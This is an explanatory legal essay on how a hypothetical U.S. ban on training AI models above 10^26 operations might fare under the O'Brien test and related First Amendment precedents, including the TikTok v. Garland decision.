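# Compute-threshold bans on frontier AI training under the O'Brien test

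## What is a compute-threshold ban, and why would free-speech law apply to it?

A compute-threshold ban is a law that forbids training an artificial intelligence model with more than a set number of arithmetic operations. Supporters want to stop developers from building the most capable systems, which they consider the most dangerous, and they use the amount of computation as the trigger because a developer can estimate it before training starts. No American court has ruled on such a ban. If Congress passed one, developers would almost certainly sue, probably relying in part on the First Amendment, which bars laws "abridging the freedom of speech." The government would reply that it had regulated an industrial activity and that any effect on speech was incidental. Courts judge laws of that type by a test from *United States v. O'Brien*, a 1968 Supreme Court decision about a man who burned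 his draft card in protest.

### What the ban would count

An AI model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called parameters or "weights," arranged in a particular structure. Training sets those numbers. For a language model, the developer gathers a huge amount of text and splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The training software has the model predict each token from the ones before it, compares the prediction with the real text, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct token more probable. After trillions of tokens, the weights contain what the model has learned about grammar, facts and programming, and they determine what it outputs. Anyone with a copy of the weights and good enough hardware can run the model without training it again.

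Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, warn against confusing that total with a computer's speed. An Nvidia A100, a chip for AI work, can perform up to 312 trillion operations per second. At that rate, it would perform about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week.

Developers don't need to count the operations one by one. For a language model, the usual estimate is:

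training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 in the formula comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). Making a prediction (the "forward pass") takes about two operations per parameter for each token, roughly a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to correct the weights (the "backward pass") takes about four more, for a total of six. *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a paper on methods for studying how models scale, still uses this accounting. The European Commission (2025) also adopted the formula in its guidelines on the EU's AI Act.

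The formula is approximate because it leaves out some work that grows with the length of text a model handles at once, though for large models this is a small share of the total. "Mixture-of-experts" models use only some of their weights for any given token, and only those active weights go into the formula. *Thomson* (2026), a paper on one such family of models, explains this in its compute estimates. Two models with the same total number of weights can therefore fall on opposite sides of a legal threshold.

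Take a model with 500 billion parameters (5 × 10^11), all of them active, and 30 trillion training tokens (3 × 10^13):

6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^25 operations

That is just under a threshold of 10^26. If the developer doubles the number of tokens and changes nothing else, the total rises to 1.8 × 10^26, which is over the threshold. The developer would cross it at a little over 33 trillion tokens, or about 11% more text. The subject of the extra text doesn't affect the calculation.

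The European Commission also accepts an estimate based on hardware, which multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they run, their peak speed, and the share of that speed they actually reach. One of its worked examples assumes that Nvidia's H100 chip reaches 50% of its peak of 989 trillion operations per second. At that rate, reaching 10^26 operations would take around 23,000 chips running for 100 days.

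Few organizations besides the leading companies can afford that. A ban at 10^26 operations would forbid training runs that those companies already carry out. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates that xAI's Grok-3 was the first model to pass 10^26, in February 2025. Extrapolating from the trend, the group projected around 30 such models by the start of 2027. The largest training run in its published findings, for Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 operations, roughly five times the threshold.

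### A sample statute

Real proposals come with agencies, licenses, definitions and exceptions, any of which could change the legal analysis. A bare version makes the constitutional question easier to see:

> No person may train an AI model using more than 10^26 operations.

Suppose Congress enacts this ban nationwide, with criminal penalties and no exemption for universities, safety research, or models that will never leave the laboratory. The text does not mention anything a model might say. The threshold and the penalties both have real counterparts. LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, a summary of a 2025 Senate bill, gives a threshold of 10^26, and the Office of Senator Sanders' *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* lists prison terms of up to 20 years.

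The compute thresholds governments have adopted are much milder. As Heim and Koessler describe them, the EU's threshold of 10^25 triggers duties to evaluate a model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. A 2023 U.S. executive order, since revoked, required companies to notify the government about models above 10^26 and share their test results. A developer could meet all of these requirements and keep training, whereas the only way to comply with the sample statute is to use less compute.

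The method of counting compute would also matter far more under a criminal ban. The European Commission includes compute used to generate private synthetic training data, even samples the developer discards, but excludes safety testing and exploratory research. Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run, partly because developers often fine-tune the same model many times afterwards and re-measuring each time would be impractical. The Commission also allows estimates a 30% margin of error. For the model in the example, 30% above the estimate is 1.17 × 10^26, so an honest developer could not be sure of staying within the law. That uncertainty may be tolerable when crossing the threshold only means more paperwork, but it is harder to defend when the penalty is prison, so a real ban would need a much more careful definition. The simplest assumption for the sample statute is that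 every operation used to train the model counts, including later fine-tuning.

### Why this could be a speech case at all

Scientific American's *Does the First Amendment Confer a ‘Right to Compute’?* discusses a case much like this, a government ban on training or using models beyond a certain size, and outlines how each side might argue. Defenders would say that the ban targets computation, that large models often have nothing to do with expression, and that any harm to artists or writers is a side effect. Opponents would answer that producing prose, images, music and video is a key use of generative AI, so a cap on computation largely restricts making those things.

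The opponents' argument is simplest if the text that models produce is itself protected speech, but that is disputed. Salib (2024) argues that it is not, while TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) argues that it is. The TechFreedom paper also discusses one of the few court rulings on the point. The mother of a teenager who killed himself after conversations with a Character.AI chatbot sued the company, and in 2025 a federal district court in Florida declined to dismiss her suit on First Amendment grounds. The parties later settled, so no higher court will rule on the case.

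Developers could also claim their own speech rights. They choose what data goes into a model, then train it further to adopt a certain tone or refuse certain requests. Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, builds on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 case where the Supreme Court treated social media companies' decisions about which posts to carry as editorial judgment. Özden (2026), in *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn’t Make*, relies instead on *303 Creative v. Elenis*, the 2023 decision that let a web designer refuse to make wedding sites for same-sex couples. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic's models for uses the company would not allow, including mass domestic surveillance. Özden argues that meeting the demand would have meant creating new models with different attitudes, and that the government cannot force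 a company to do that.

These arguments seem strongest when the government dictates how a model should behave. The sample statute leaves every such choice to the developer, as long as the training run is small enough. A developer would have to argue that size is an expressive choice, or that some things can only be said with a bigger model.

People who read and write with these systems may also have a free-speech claim. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that the First Amendment probably protects what humans use language models to create, while giving the models no rights of their own. Mark and Scher want legally durable ways to restrict dangerous AI, so they have little reason to exaggerate the constitutional obstacles. This version of the claim may be the hardest for the government to dismiss, because a court can accept it without deciding whether software can speak. Its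 weakness is that the ban would deny users only future models, and nobody can say exactly what they would have written with them.

Whether training a model is itself expression remains an open question, and these arguments don't show that the ban is unconstitutional. But they are probably enough that a court would have to take the First Amendment seriously, and the court would then decide how closely to examine the law.

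### Three levels of review

That decision depends first on whether the law is content-based, meaning that it targets speech because of what it communicates, or content-neutral. Scientific American gives the example of a city, which may limit the volume of all outdoor concerts but not the volume of only one genre. On its face, the sample statute is like the general volume limit, because it counts 60 trillion tokens of love poetry the same as 60 trillion tokens of virology papers. But a law can also be content-based because of the reasons behind it, as the Supreme Court majority repeated in *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025), a case about age checks on pornographic websites.

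A court would also need the concept of an incidental burden, which is the effect on expression of a law aimed at something else. The Supreme Court illustrated this in *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026) with an ordinance against outdoor fires. The ordinance stops a protester from burning a flag in the street, but it applies to every fire regardless of message, so the protester cannot demand the strictest review.

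*Chiles* also limits how far the government can take this argument. Colorado had banned "conversion therapy" for minors and said that it was regulating treatment, which is conduct. The counselor who sued only talked with her clients. The Supreme Court held, by eight votes to one, that the law regulated speech as applied to her, whatever the state called it. So Congress could not get more lenient review of the sample statute simply by labeling training as computation, because a court would look at what the ban restricts.

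Having done that, the court would choose among three levels of review.

| Level of review | When it usually applies | What the law must satisfy | Who usually wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Content-based laws | A compelling interest, pursued by the means that restrict speech least | The challenger, almost always |
| Intermediate scrutiny | Content-neutral laws and incidental burdens | An important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, without burdening substantially more speech than necessary | More often the government, but challengers do win |
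| Rational-basis review | Laws that restrict no protected speech | A legitimate aim and some conceivable reason to think the law serves it | The government, almost always |

The first two rows differ greatly. In *Paxton*, the Supreme Court said it had upheld only one law under strict scrutiny in a First Amendment case, a ban on material support for foreign terrorist organizations. It added that strict scrutiny serves its purpose only if it is "fatal in fact" outside truly extraordinary circumstances.

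*Paxton* shows that a law's survival can depend on which standard a court applies. Texas required certain websites with sexual material to verify that visitors were adults. The district court applied strict scrutiny and blocked the law, pointing out that the state could instead have encouraged parents to install filtering software. The appeals court applied rational-basis review and lifted the order blocking the law. The Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the law.

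Calvert (2025), in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, argues that the justices occasionally invent ways around the normal rules when those rules would lead to a result they may not like. Even if that is wrong, the level of review is hard to predict for a new kind of law. The Congressional Research Service (2025) describes the standard as "less uniform" for laws that mainly regulate non-expressive conduct. The Supreme Court has sometimes used intermediate scrutiny for them and sometimes something close to rational-basis review. Lawfare makes a similar point about AI transparency laws, where the outcome of a challenge can depend on the level a court picks.

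There is some support for applying each of the three levels of scrutiny to the sample statute. Paradis's argument about language models supports strict scrutiny, which the ban would probably fail. If a court decided that training and its products involve no protected speech, it would apply rational-basis review and probably uphold the ban. The *O'Brien* test belongs to the middle level, where the result depends much more on the government's evidence and on how Congress drafts the law.

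## What does the O'Brien test ask?

The test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. O'Brien* (1968). The Court applied the test less strictly in that case than its wording suggests, and relaxed it further in later cases. Scholars disagree about how much it protects speakers today.

### The draft card case

On March 31, 1966, David Paul O'Brien and three companions burned their draft registration cards in front of a crowd at the South Boston Courthouse. Members of the crowd attacked them, and an FBI agent took O'Brien inside for his safety. O'Brien told agents that he had acted on his beliefs and knew he was breaking the law. According to WashU's case summary, *United States v. O'Brien*, he called himself a pacifist who could not kill. At trial, he told the jury that he wanted other people to rethink their positions on the draft and the armed forces. The jury convicted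 him, and the judge sentenced him to up to six years in custody.

Forging or altering a draft card had been a crime since 1948. In 1965, with protests against the Vietnam War growing, Congress extended the ban to anyone who "knowingly destroys" or "knowingly mutilates" a card. Draft regulations already required men to carry their cards at all times, and willfully breaking those regulations was a crime, so a federal appeals court saw no valid purpose in the amendment. It concluded that Congress must have been aiming at people who destroyed their cards in public and held the amendment unconstitutional.

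The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed, by seven votes to one. The dissenter, Justice William O. Douglas, wanted to hear arguments on whether a peacetime draft was constitutional. Chief Justice Earl Warren wrote that the amendment dealt with conduct. It covered destroying a draft card in private as well as in public, whatever the person's reasons. He compared it to a law against destroying driver's licenses. He also rejected the view that "an apparently limitless variety of conduct" becomes speech whenever someone intends it to express an idea.

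Warren assumed, without deciding, that the message in O'Brien's burning of his draft card was enough to bring in the First Amendment. He then asked whether the government had a good enough reason to regulate the part of the act that wasn't speech. A court could likewise apply the test to the sample statute by assuming that training a model is partly expressive, without deciding whether it is.

### The four parts

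The Court held that a regulation of this kind is justified if it meets four conditions:

1. It is "within the constitutional power of the Government."
2. It "furthers an important or substantial governmental interest."
3. That interest is "unrelated to the suppression of free expression."
4. Its incidental limit on speech is "no greater than is essential to the furtherance of that interest."

The condition about constitutional power requires that the government could regulate the conduct if speech were not an issue. The law in O'Brien's case met this condition easily because the Constitution lets Congress raise armies. For the sample statute, Congress would probably rely on its power over interstate commerce. The Supreme Court has read that power broadly enough to cover marijuana that patients grow at home for their own use. Training a frontier model takes thousands of purchased chips and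 usually ends in a product for a national market, so a federal ban is unlikely to fail this condition.

Warren supported the government's interest by listing several uses of draft cards. A man could show his card to prove he had registered, and in a national crisis officials could use it to check quickly whether he was fit for induction. The card listed the address of his local draft board and the number the board needed to find his file, and it carried a reminder to report a change of address. Destroying cards also made forgery and other abuses harder to trace. Some of these benefits are modest, but together they satisfied the Court that the government had a substantial interest in keeping the cards available.

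That interest was unrelated to suppressing expression because the harm came from losing the card. The draft system would have suffered the same harm if O'Brien had burned his card alone at home. Warren contrasted this with *Stromberg v. California*, a 1931 case about a state law that punished people for displaying a flag to express opposition to organized government. That law targeted the message itself, so California could not defend it as a regulation of conduct.

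Warren discussed the last condition only briefly, writing that the Court could see no alternative that would protect the cards more precisely than a ban on destroying them. The existing regulation about carrying cards did not make the amendment unnecessary, since Congress may protect the same interest in more than one way. The two also differed, because a man who burned somebody else's card would violate the amendment but not the regulation. This reasoning would help the government answer the argument that other laws already punish some of the harms a compute-threshold ban is meant to prevent.

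Justice John Marshall Harlan joined the opinion but added that a speaker might still have a First Amendment claim in the rare case where a law passes all four parts of the test yet completely prevents him from reaching a significant audience. O'Brien had many other ways to oppose the war, so Harlan voted to uphold his conviction.

### Why the motives of Congress did not save O'Brien

O'Brien also argued that Congress passed the amendment to silence protesters, and he had some evidence. Members of Congress complained in a Senate committee report about the "defiant destruction" of cards by "dissident persons who disapprove of national policy," and in a House report about people who openly encouraged others to defy the government. Karst writes in *O'Brien, United States v. 391 U.S. 367 (1968)* that the legislative history clearly showed antiwar protest was the target.

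The U.S. Supreme Court refused to strike the law down on that ground. Only three members of Congress had spoken about the substance of the amendment, and the House passed it by 393 votes to 1. Warren pointed out that one legislator's reason for giving a speech may not be the reason hundreds of others vote for a bill. He wrote that striking the law down would achieve little, because Congress could pass the same text again after somebody made a "wiser" speech about it. He added that both committee reports also expressed concern about disruption to the draft.

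The opinion did leave room for challenges based on a law's inevitable effects. Warren discussed a 1936 decision against a tax on newspapers and a 1960 case about city boundaries that officials had allegedly redrawn to exclude Black voters. He read those laws as vulnerable because of their unavoidable effects, regardless of intent. The draft card amendment had no such effect, since people can destroy a card without expressing anything.

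If Congress enacted the sample statute, developers probably could not defeat it just by quoting a senator who was angry about a chatbot's political answers. But they could still use the quotation to argue that the statute is content-based, under the rule restated in *Paxton* that a law's reasons can make it so. If a court agreed, the O'Brien test would not apply. That rule and Warren's refusal to examine motives are in some tension, and a judge would have some freedom to emphasize one or the other.

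### How the last condition became easier to meet

In four decisions between 1984 and 2006, the Supreme Court moved away from reading "no greater than is essential" literally. Under a literal reading, a law would fail whenever a judge could think of a milder one that worked equally well.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Clark v. Community for Creative Non-Violence* (1984) concerned a winter protest in Washington, D.C., about homelessness. The National Park Service allowed the protesters to put up two symbolic tent cities, one for 50 people in Lafayette Park, across from the White House, and one for up to 100 on the National Mall. But it would not let anybody sleep in the tents, because its rules forbade camping there. The protesters argued that sleeping outside in winter was part of their message, and an appeals court agreed by six votes to five.

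The Supreme Court upheld the ban on sleeping. It first applied the rule for "time, place, or manner" restrictions, such as limits on a concert's volume or a parade's route. The government must justify such a restriction without reference to the content of the speech, tailor it narrowly to a significant interest, and leave open ample alternative ways to communicate. The Court then said that the O'Brien standard was "little, if any, different." It reasoned that time, place, or manner rules often limit speech directly, so it would be odd to demand more of a law that targets conduct and affects speech only incidentally. The two dissenters, Justices Thurgood Marshall and William Brennan, also saw no substantial difference between the tests, but they objected that the majority had not seriously examined the government's reasons.

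The appeals court had suggested milder measures, such as limiting the size, length or frequency of protests. The U.S. Supreme Court dismissed these as only a disagreement with the Park Service about how much protection the parks needed, and said that judges have no authority to replace the Park Service as manager of the parks. It was enough that the parks would suffer more harm without the ban than with it. The Court also put the initial burden on protesters to show that their conduct is expressive, so a developer who objected to a compute limit would first have to show that training is expressive.

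A year later, in *United States v. Albertini*, the Supreme Court turned the comparison into a formula. James Albertini had destroyed documents at an Air Force base in Hawaii in 1972, and the base's commander had barred him from returning. In 1981 he went back during a public open house and protested peacefully against the nuclear arms race. The Court upheld his conviction for reentering the base. It held that a neutral law's burden on speech is no greater than essential if the law promotes a substantial interest "that would be achieved less effectively absent the regulation."

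O'Brien's wording suggests that a judge would compare the law with milder laws that might do the same job. Under the Albertini formula, the judge instead compares it with having no such law, so almost any law that works at all will pass.

*Ward v. Rock Against Racism* (1989) restored some of the stricter meaning. New York City required performers at a Central Park bandshell to use the city's sound equipment and technician, to keep concerts from disturbing the neighbors. The Supreme Court upheld the requirement, repeated the Albertini formula, and said that the government need not choose the least restrictive means. But it also said that a regulation may not be "substantially broader than necessary." In particular, the government may not place a substantial part of the burden on speech unrelated to its goal.

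In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), the Court returned to the more lenient version. Congress had passed a law denying federal funds to universities unless their law schools gave military recruiters the same access to students as other employers. Many law schools wanted to keep the recruiters out because they objected to the military's policy on gay service members. The Court held unanimously that the law regulated conduct, and added that it would pass the O'Brien test even if the conduct were expressive. The appeals court had faulted the government for offering no evidence that the law was necessary or effective. The Supreme Court applied the Albertini formula instead, and said it was enough that the law made recruiting more effective. It left Congress to judge whether the military could recruit well enough by other means.

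The wording a court chooses could matter a great deal for a compute-threshold ban. Suppose the government's own experts thought that licensing large training runs would remove nine-tenths of the danger while letting most of them go ahead. O'Brien's last condition, read literally, would make a total ban hard to defend. A judge who followed *FAIR* would ask only whether the country would be safer with the ban than with no restriction, and would probably uphold it. *Ward* falls in between, because a developer could argue under it that the ban also stops many harmless runs.

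### Is the test stricter than its reputation?

Precedents like these help explain why many scholars consider intermediate scrutiny weak. One wrote in 2012 that virtually all laws pass it. Valeska, a law professor at Loyola University Chicago, argues in *Intermediate Scrutiny as Proportionality Review in First Amendment Doctrine* (2026) that this view is out of date. Valeska divides the history into three periods.

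From the late 1930s to the early 1960s, the Supreme Court often scrutinized neutral laws that limited speech. For example, it struck down bans on handing out leaflets because cities could punish littering instead. The Court was more lenient from *O'Brien* until the early 1990s. Valeska notes that in *O'Brien* the Court spent only one sentence on less restrictive alternatives and never asked for evidence that the ban on destroying draft cards helped the draft. The legal scholar John Hart Ely suggested in 1975 that the justices were keeping their tougher standards for familiar forms of expression, such as pamphlets and rallies. If Ely was right, those standards would probably not have covered AI training.

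According to Valeska, courts have moved toward "proportionality review" since the 1990s. Judges ask for evidence, assess how much a law burdens speakers, and expect the government to explain why narrower measures would not work. The Supreme Court started asking for a factual record in the *Turner Broadcasting* cases about cable television, and took alternatives more seriously in *McCullen v. Coakley* (2014), a case about protest-free zones around abortion clinics. In 2021 it struck down a California rule that made charities disclose their major donors to the state, partly because California could not show that it relied on the information to catch fraud.

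The Court decided *FAIR* well into the supposedly stricter period, so the case fits this account poorly. The laws in the California case and *McCullen* also directly affected association and speech on public sidewalks, respectively, whereas the government would describe a compute limit as a general rule on conduct. Still, in *Clark* the Court treated the O'Brien test as nearly identical to the time, place and manner rule that it later applied in *McCullen*, so developers would have a good argument that the same demands apply to both.

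Valeska's second kind of evidence is a dataset of 434 federal appeals court decisions from 2006 through 2025. Valeska searched the Westlaw legal database for First Amendment cases that used intermediate scrutiny or one of its variants, followed the citations to find more, and left out cases that courts resolved before reaching the test. Each case counts once, as a win for the challenger if the challenger won any relief under intermediate scrutiny. Valeska compares the dataset with a study by another law professor, Ashutosh Bhagwat, which covers decisions from 1983 to 2005.

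| Type of case | Challenger wins | Government wins | Challenger success rate, 2006–2025 | Rate in Bhagwat's study, 1983–2005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content-neutral laws, including O'Brien cases | 81 | 150 | 35% | 19% |
| Commercial speech, such as advertising | 47 | 38 | 55% | 39% |
| Speech by public employees | 27 | 32 | 46% | 50% |
| Laws on strip clubs and similar businesses | 10 | 32 | 24% | 35% |
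| Campaign finance and disclosure rules | 8 | 9 | 47% | Not given |
| All cases | 173 | 261 | 40% | 27% |

The government still won 60% of the time overall, and 65% of the time when defending content-neutral laws. But challengers to content-neutral laws therefore won 35% of the time, nearly double the earlier rate, and a developer with that chance of winning would have good reason to sue.

The article relies on reading the opinions, since Valeska did not measure statistically which features of a law made it more likely to fail, but the examples show some clear patterns. In a 2020 case, an appeals court ruled against Oklahoma City, which had barred people from standing on many road medians for safety reasons. The city could not point to any accidents involving pedestrians on medians. It had also failed to address narrower options, such as closing only the most dangerous medians, and people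 who held signs on the sidewalk instead were harder for drivers to see. In a 2014 case about what insurance claims administrators could tell customers, Connecticut lost partly because its law covered only some of the companies that could cause the supposed problem. Other courts have been more forgiving. In 2025, one upheld a restriction on adult entertainment despite similar gaps, reasoning that intermediate scrutiny is mainly meant to prevent laws that cover too much.

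The success rates need careful interpretation. Appeals court decisions are not a random sample of laws. Nobody sues over most laws, many lawsuits end before an appeal, and challengers may have become better at choosing their cases. Valeska acknowledges that the data cannot separate stricter judges from changes in the laws, the litigants or the politics of the time.

The definition of a win is also generous. The appeals court decision in *Paxton* counts as a win for the pornography websites because the court blocked a requirement to display health warnings, even though it let Texas enforce the age checks, the law's main purpose. Later reversals appear in footnotes and do not change the totals, which can therefore overstate either side's wins. For example, the appeals court decision in *McCullen* counts as a government win, although the Supreme Court later struck down the law.

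The trend within the period doesn't clearly support the theory either. Challengers won 43% of cases from 2006 to 2015 but only 36% from 2016 to 2025, and content-neutral laws account for part of the drop. Valeska suggests that governments may have responded to stricter review by writing narrower laws and collecting better evidence. That is plausible, but then either a rise or a fall in the success rate would be consistent with stricter review, so the rate alone is not a test of the claim. The detailed reasoning in cases like Oklahoma City's is better evidence, though Valeska does not report how many of the 434 opinions contain such reasoning.

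The most relevant cases for a compute-threshold ban are the few in which courts used the O'Brien test itself. Valeska's appendix lists 16 decisions from 2006 through 2024 under O'Brien, some of them also under another test. Challengers won three, or about 19%, which is no better than Bhagwat's figure for content-neutral laws in the earlier period. The Supreme Court later vacated one of those three decisions, which had gone against a Florida social media law. The sample is too small to prove that O'Brien cases are harder to win. If challengers had a 35% chance in each case, they would still win three or fewer out of 16 about 13% of the time. But these results offer little support for the idea that laws regulating conduct now face much tougher review.

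The choice of court could also matter. Challengers won half of their 18 cases in the First Circuit but only 24% of 21 cases in the D.C. Circuit, which often hears challenges to federal action. Valeska warns against reading much into such small numbers. The Supreme Court's direction is also uncertain. Valeska sees its 2025 decisions in *Paxton* and *TikTok v. Garland* as possible steps back toward the leniency of the O'Brien era.

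## How did the Supreme Court apply intermediate scrutiny to the TikTok law?

*TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025) is the closest recent precedent for a compute-threshold ban. Congress had restricted a popular technology for national security reasons, the owner and some users challenged the law on free-speech grounds, and the government relied on predictions about harm that might not have happened yet. The Court upheld the law without a dissent. However, several of its reasons depended on China's role, and it warned against applying the decision too widely.

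### What Congress required

TikTok is a short-video app with about 170 million users in the United States. When the case began, its ultimate owner was ByteDance, a company with operations in China, where the law requires it to assist the government's intelligence work. President Trump ordered ByteDance to give up its American TikTok business in 2020. In 2021 and 2022, ByteDance negotiated a security agreement that would have let it keep the app, but federal officials found its final offer inadequate.

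Congress responded with the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act, which President Biden signed in April 2024. From January 19, 2025, the Act barred app stores and internet hosting companies from distributing, maintaining or updating TikTok in the United States. The ban would end if ByteDance sold the app and the President found that the sale had removed Chinese control. The buyer could not cooperate with ByteDance on the recommendation algorithm, the software that picks videos for each user. The Act also let the President designate other apps controlled by foreign adversaries.

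ByteDance, its American subsidiary TikTok Inc., and two groups of TikTok users sued. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled against them in *TikTok Inc. and ByteDance Ltd. v. Merrick B. Garland* (2024). The Supreme Court heard the case on January 10, 2025, and ruled a week later, two days before the ban was due to start.

### Was it a free-speech case?

The Court never decided whether the Act was subject to First Amendment scrutiny. On its face, the Act regulated who could own TikTok, not its users. The challengers could not name a case in which the Court had treated a rule about corporate control as a direct regulation of expression.

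The petitioners' better argument was that the Act placed a disproportionate burden on people engaged in expression. Such a burden can trigger First Amendment review even when a law regulates something else. They said a sale within the Act's 270-day deadline was commercially infeasible, so the Act was effectively a ban, and the government did not contest this. The Court agreed that such a ban "certainly burdens those users' expressive activity in a non-trivial way." But it said it had no clear framework for deciding when such a burden triggers closer review, and it declined to create one. Instead, it assumed that the First Amendment applied and asked whether the Act would survive, much as Chief Justice Warren had done with O'Brien's burning of his draft card.

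A court could likewise assume that heightened review applies to the sample statute, but that would give developers only limited reassurance. A judge who expects to uphold a law can assume heightened review without changing the result, so the assumption is weak evidence of what would happen in a closer case.

The Court gave some reasons for doubting that heightened review applied. One was the Act's focus on a foreign adversary, which would not help the government defend a limit on American developers. Another was the number of causal steps between the regulation and the burden on speech, which might help the government more. The sample statute would stop a training run, which would prevent a model from producing text that someone would have used to express something. TikTok's users could point to speech that already existed, including more than 5.5 billion videos that Americans uploaded in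 2023.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor did not join this part of the opinion because she thought the First Amendment clearly applied. In her view, TikTok expresses itself by compiling and curating videos, and the Act prevented anyone from distributing that expression unless ByteDance sold the app. The D.C. Circuit had also rejected the government's claim that the case involved no free-speech issue, partly because the Act singled out TikTok. The sample statute names no company, so developers would find it harder to use that reasoning.

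### Why the Court found the Act content-neutral

The Supreme Court first looked at the text of the TikTok provisions, which applied because of Chinese control, regardless of the videos' content. It noted that the challengers could not avoid or lessen the Act's effects by changing their speech. That observation fits the sample statute well, because a developer planning a run of 2 × 10^26 operations would still break the law even if it removed every political document from the training data.

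The government's main reason for the Act was to stop China from collecting Americans' personal data. The Court called this reason "decidedly content agnostic" because it neither referred to what people said on TikTok nor reflected disagreement with it. A spy could use TikTok's data whatever the videos were about, but some of the dangers of AI come from the information a model gives its users. Preventing AI systems from helping with cyberattacks may therefore be a less neutral goal than it seems, and the government's analogy to the TikTok law works better for some dangers than for others.

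The challengers also objected that the Act singled out one speaker. The Court acknowledged that laws favoring some speakers over others can be a disguised way to control content. But it decided that TikTok had special characteristics that justified the different treatment: its scale and a foreign adversary's ability to use it to gather data. The sample statute would apply to everyone, although in practice it would restrict only a few companies.

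The challengers also argued that the Act was content-based because it exempted apps used mainly for product, business or travel reviews from the President's power to designate other apps. The Court did not have to decide this, because the exemption did not affect the part of the Act that named TikTok. A compute-threshold ban that exempted medical models, for example, could be harder to defend. A developer of general-purpose models would be challenging the same rule that contained the exemption, so a court could not set the issue aside as easily.

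### The government's fear about data

The Court readily found an important government interest. TikTok collects a lot of information, and if a user allows access to a phone's contact list, that can include details about people who have never used the app. The government feared that China could use such data to track federal employees, blackmail people and spy on companies.

The challengers agreed that it was important to prevent China from using ByteDance to obtain Americans' data, but they said China was unlikely to do so because it had better ways to get the information. The Court replied that judges must give substantial deference to Congress's predictions, a rule it took from an earlier case about cable television. It was enough that Congress had reasonably inferred from substantial evidence that China might use ByteDance this way, whether or not it had already done so.

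Some evidence supported that inference. The D.C. Circuit wrote that China had taken large amounts of personal data from the federal government's personnel office and financial data on 147 million Americans from a credit-reporting agency, and had "almost certainly" extracted health data on nearly 80 million people from an insurer. Former employees had also said that TikTok shared American users' data on internal systems that ByteDance staff in China could access.

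If Congress enacted the sample statute, this part of the decision would help the government answer the objection that no model trained with more than 10^26 operations has caused a catastrophe, because it allows Congress to act before the harm occurs. But the prediction about TikTok concerned a known actor that had done similar things before, while a prediction that larger models will be more dangerous requires inferring from the behavior of existing systems to systems that nobody has built.

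The challengers also argued that the Act left out other apps that were just as capable of collecting data. The Supreme Court answered that the government does not have to address a whole problem at once. Developers could expect the same answer if they complained that the sample statute ignores dangerous models trained with less compute.

### The justification that involved speech

The government's second reason for the Act was that it feared China would secretly change which videos Americans saw, for example to influence public debate. The challengers argued that this reason was content-based, that it tainted the whole Act, and that strict scrutiny should therefore apply.

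The Court had never decided which level of review applies when Congress has both a content-neutral reason and a content-based reason for a law, and it didn't decide that here. It used the test the challengers proposed, asking whether Congress would have passed the Act without the second reason. It found enough evidence that Congress would have. A House committee report focused overwhelmingly on data, no legislator appeared to dispute the data risks, and the bill had passed by 352 votes to 65 in the House and 79 to 18 in the Senate.

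The Act also forbade cooperation on the recommendation algorithm, which seemed to suggest that data was not the real concern. The government explained that ByteDance used American data to train the algorithm and had refused to stop, and the Court accepted this explanation.

A compute-threshold ban could raise a similar dispute. Suppose a committee report has forty pages on AI-assisted cyberattacks and three on political deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings). Developers challenging the ban would quote the pages on deepfakes. Following *TikTok*, the government would reply that Congress would have passed the ban because of the cyberattack risk alone. That argument might well succeed, but the Court in *TikTok* only assumed that the challengers' test was the right one, so a later court could choose a stricter test. If most of the report were about deepfakes, the government would probably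 fail even the test used in *TikTok*.

### Narrower alternatives

The challengers suggested several milder measures, including disclosure requirements, limits on data sharing and the security agreement that ByteDance had offered. As the D.C. Circuit described that agreement, a separate American subsidiary would have guarded users' data, the software company Oracle would have inspected TikTok's source code, and the government could have ordered a shutdown in some circumstances. According to TikTok, the negotiations included at least 14 meetings or calls. Officials still objected that some data would flow to China, that they could not monitor compliance, and that they did not trust ByteDance.

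The Supreme Court combined the lenient *Albertini* formula with *Ward*'s stricter limit on how much speech a law may burden. Congress could choose its own solution as long as the Act met that standard, so the Court did not examine whether each alternative would work. It added that the government, unlike Massachusetts in *McCullen*, had not ignored milder approaches that had already proved effective.

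Developers who proposed licensing or safety testing in place of the sample statute would face the same deference. But they could point out that the sample statute, unlike the TikTok law, gives them no way to lift the ban. The Court stressed that Congress had imposed only a "conditional ban," which would end as soon as a sale removed Chinese control. Wang and Lee, in *The Exception That Persists*, describe how the dispute ended in a deal to put TikTok's American operations under a majority-American joint venture. Under the sample statute, a developer could change its owners, strengthen its security and pass every safety test, and the training run would still be illegal.

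Congress could add a condition, for example by allowing larger runs once a developer has shown that it can control the model. That would bring the ban closer to the TikTok law, but having officials approve AI models one by one might raise new free-speech questions. The D.C. Circuit thought ByteDance's proposed agreement raised free-speech questions of its own, because it would have involved the government in the daily running of a communications platform. By contrast, the sample statute leaves officials little discretion.

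### Different routes to the same result

Justice Neil Gorsuch voted to uphold the Act but had "serious reservations" about calling it content-neutral. He was glad that the Court had not endorsed the fear of secret manipulation as a justification, writing, "One man's 'covert content manipulation' is another's 'editorial discretion.'" He also approved of the Court's decision not to consider classified evidence that the challengers could not see. The government might therefore have trouble winning his vote if it defended a compute limit with secret test results.

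Gorsuch was nevertheless persuaded that protecting Americans' data from a foreign adversary was a compelling interest, and that the government had spent years looking for a milder solution. He thought warning users would not protect the people in their contact lists. Criminal penalties for TikTok's American employees would do little to stop China, because its agents would not fear American law. TikTok's software might also be too complex for investigators to detect violations.

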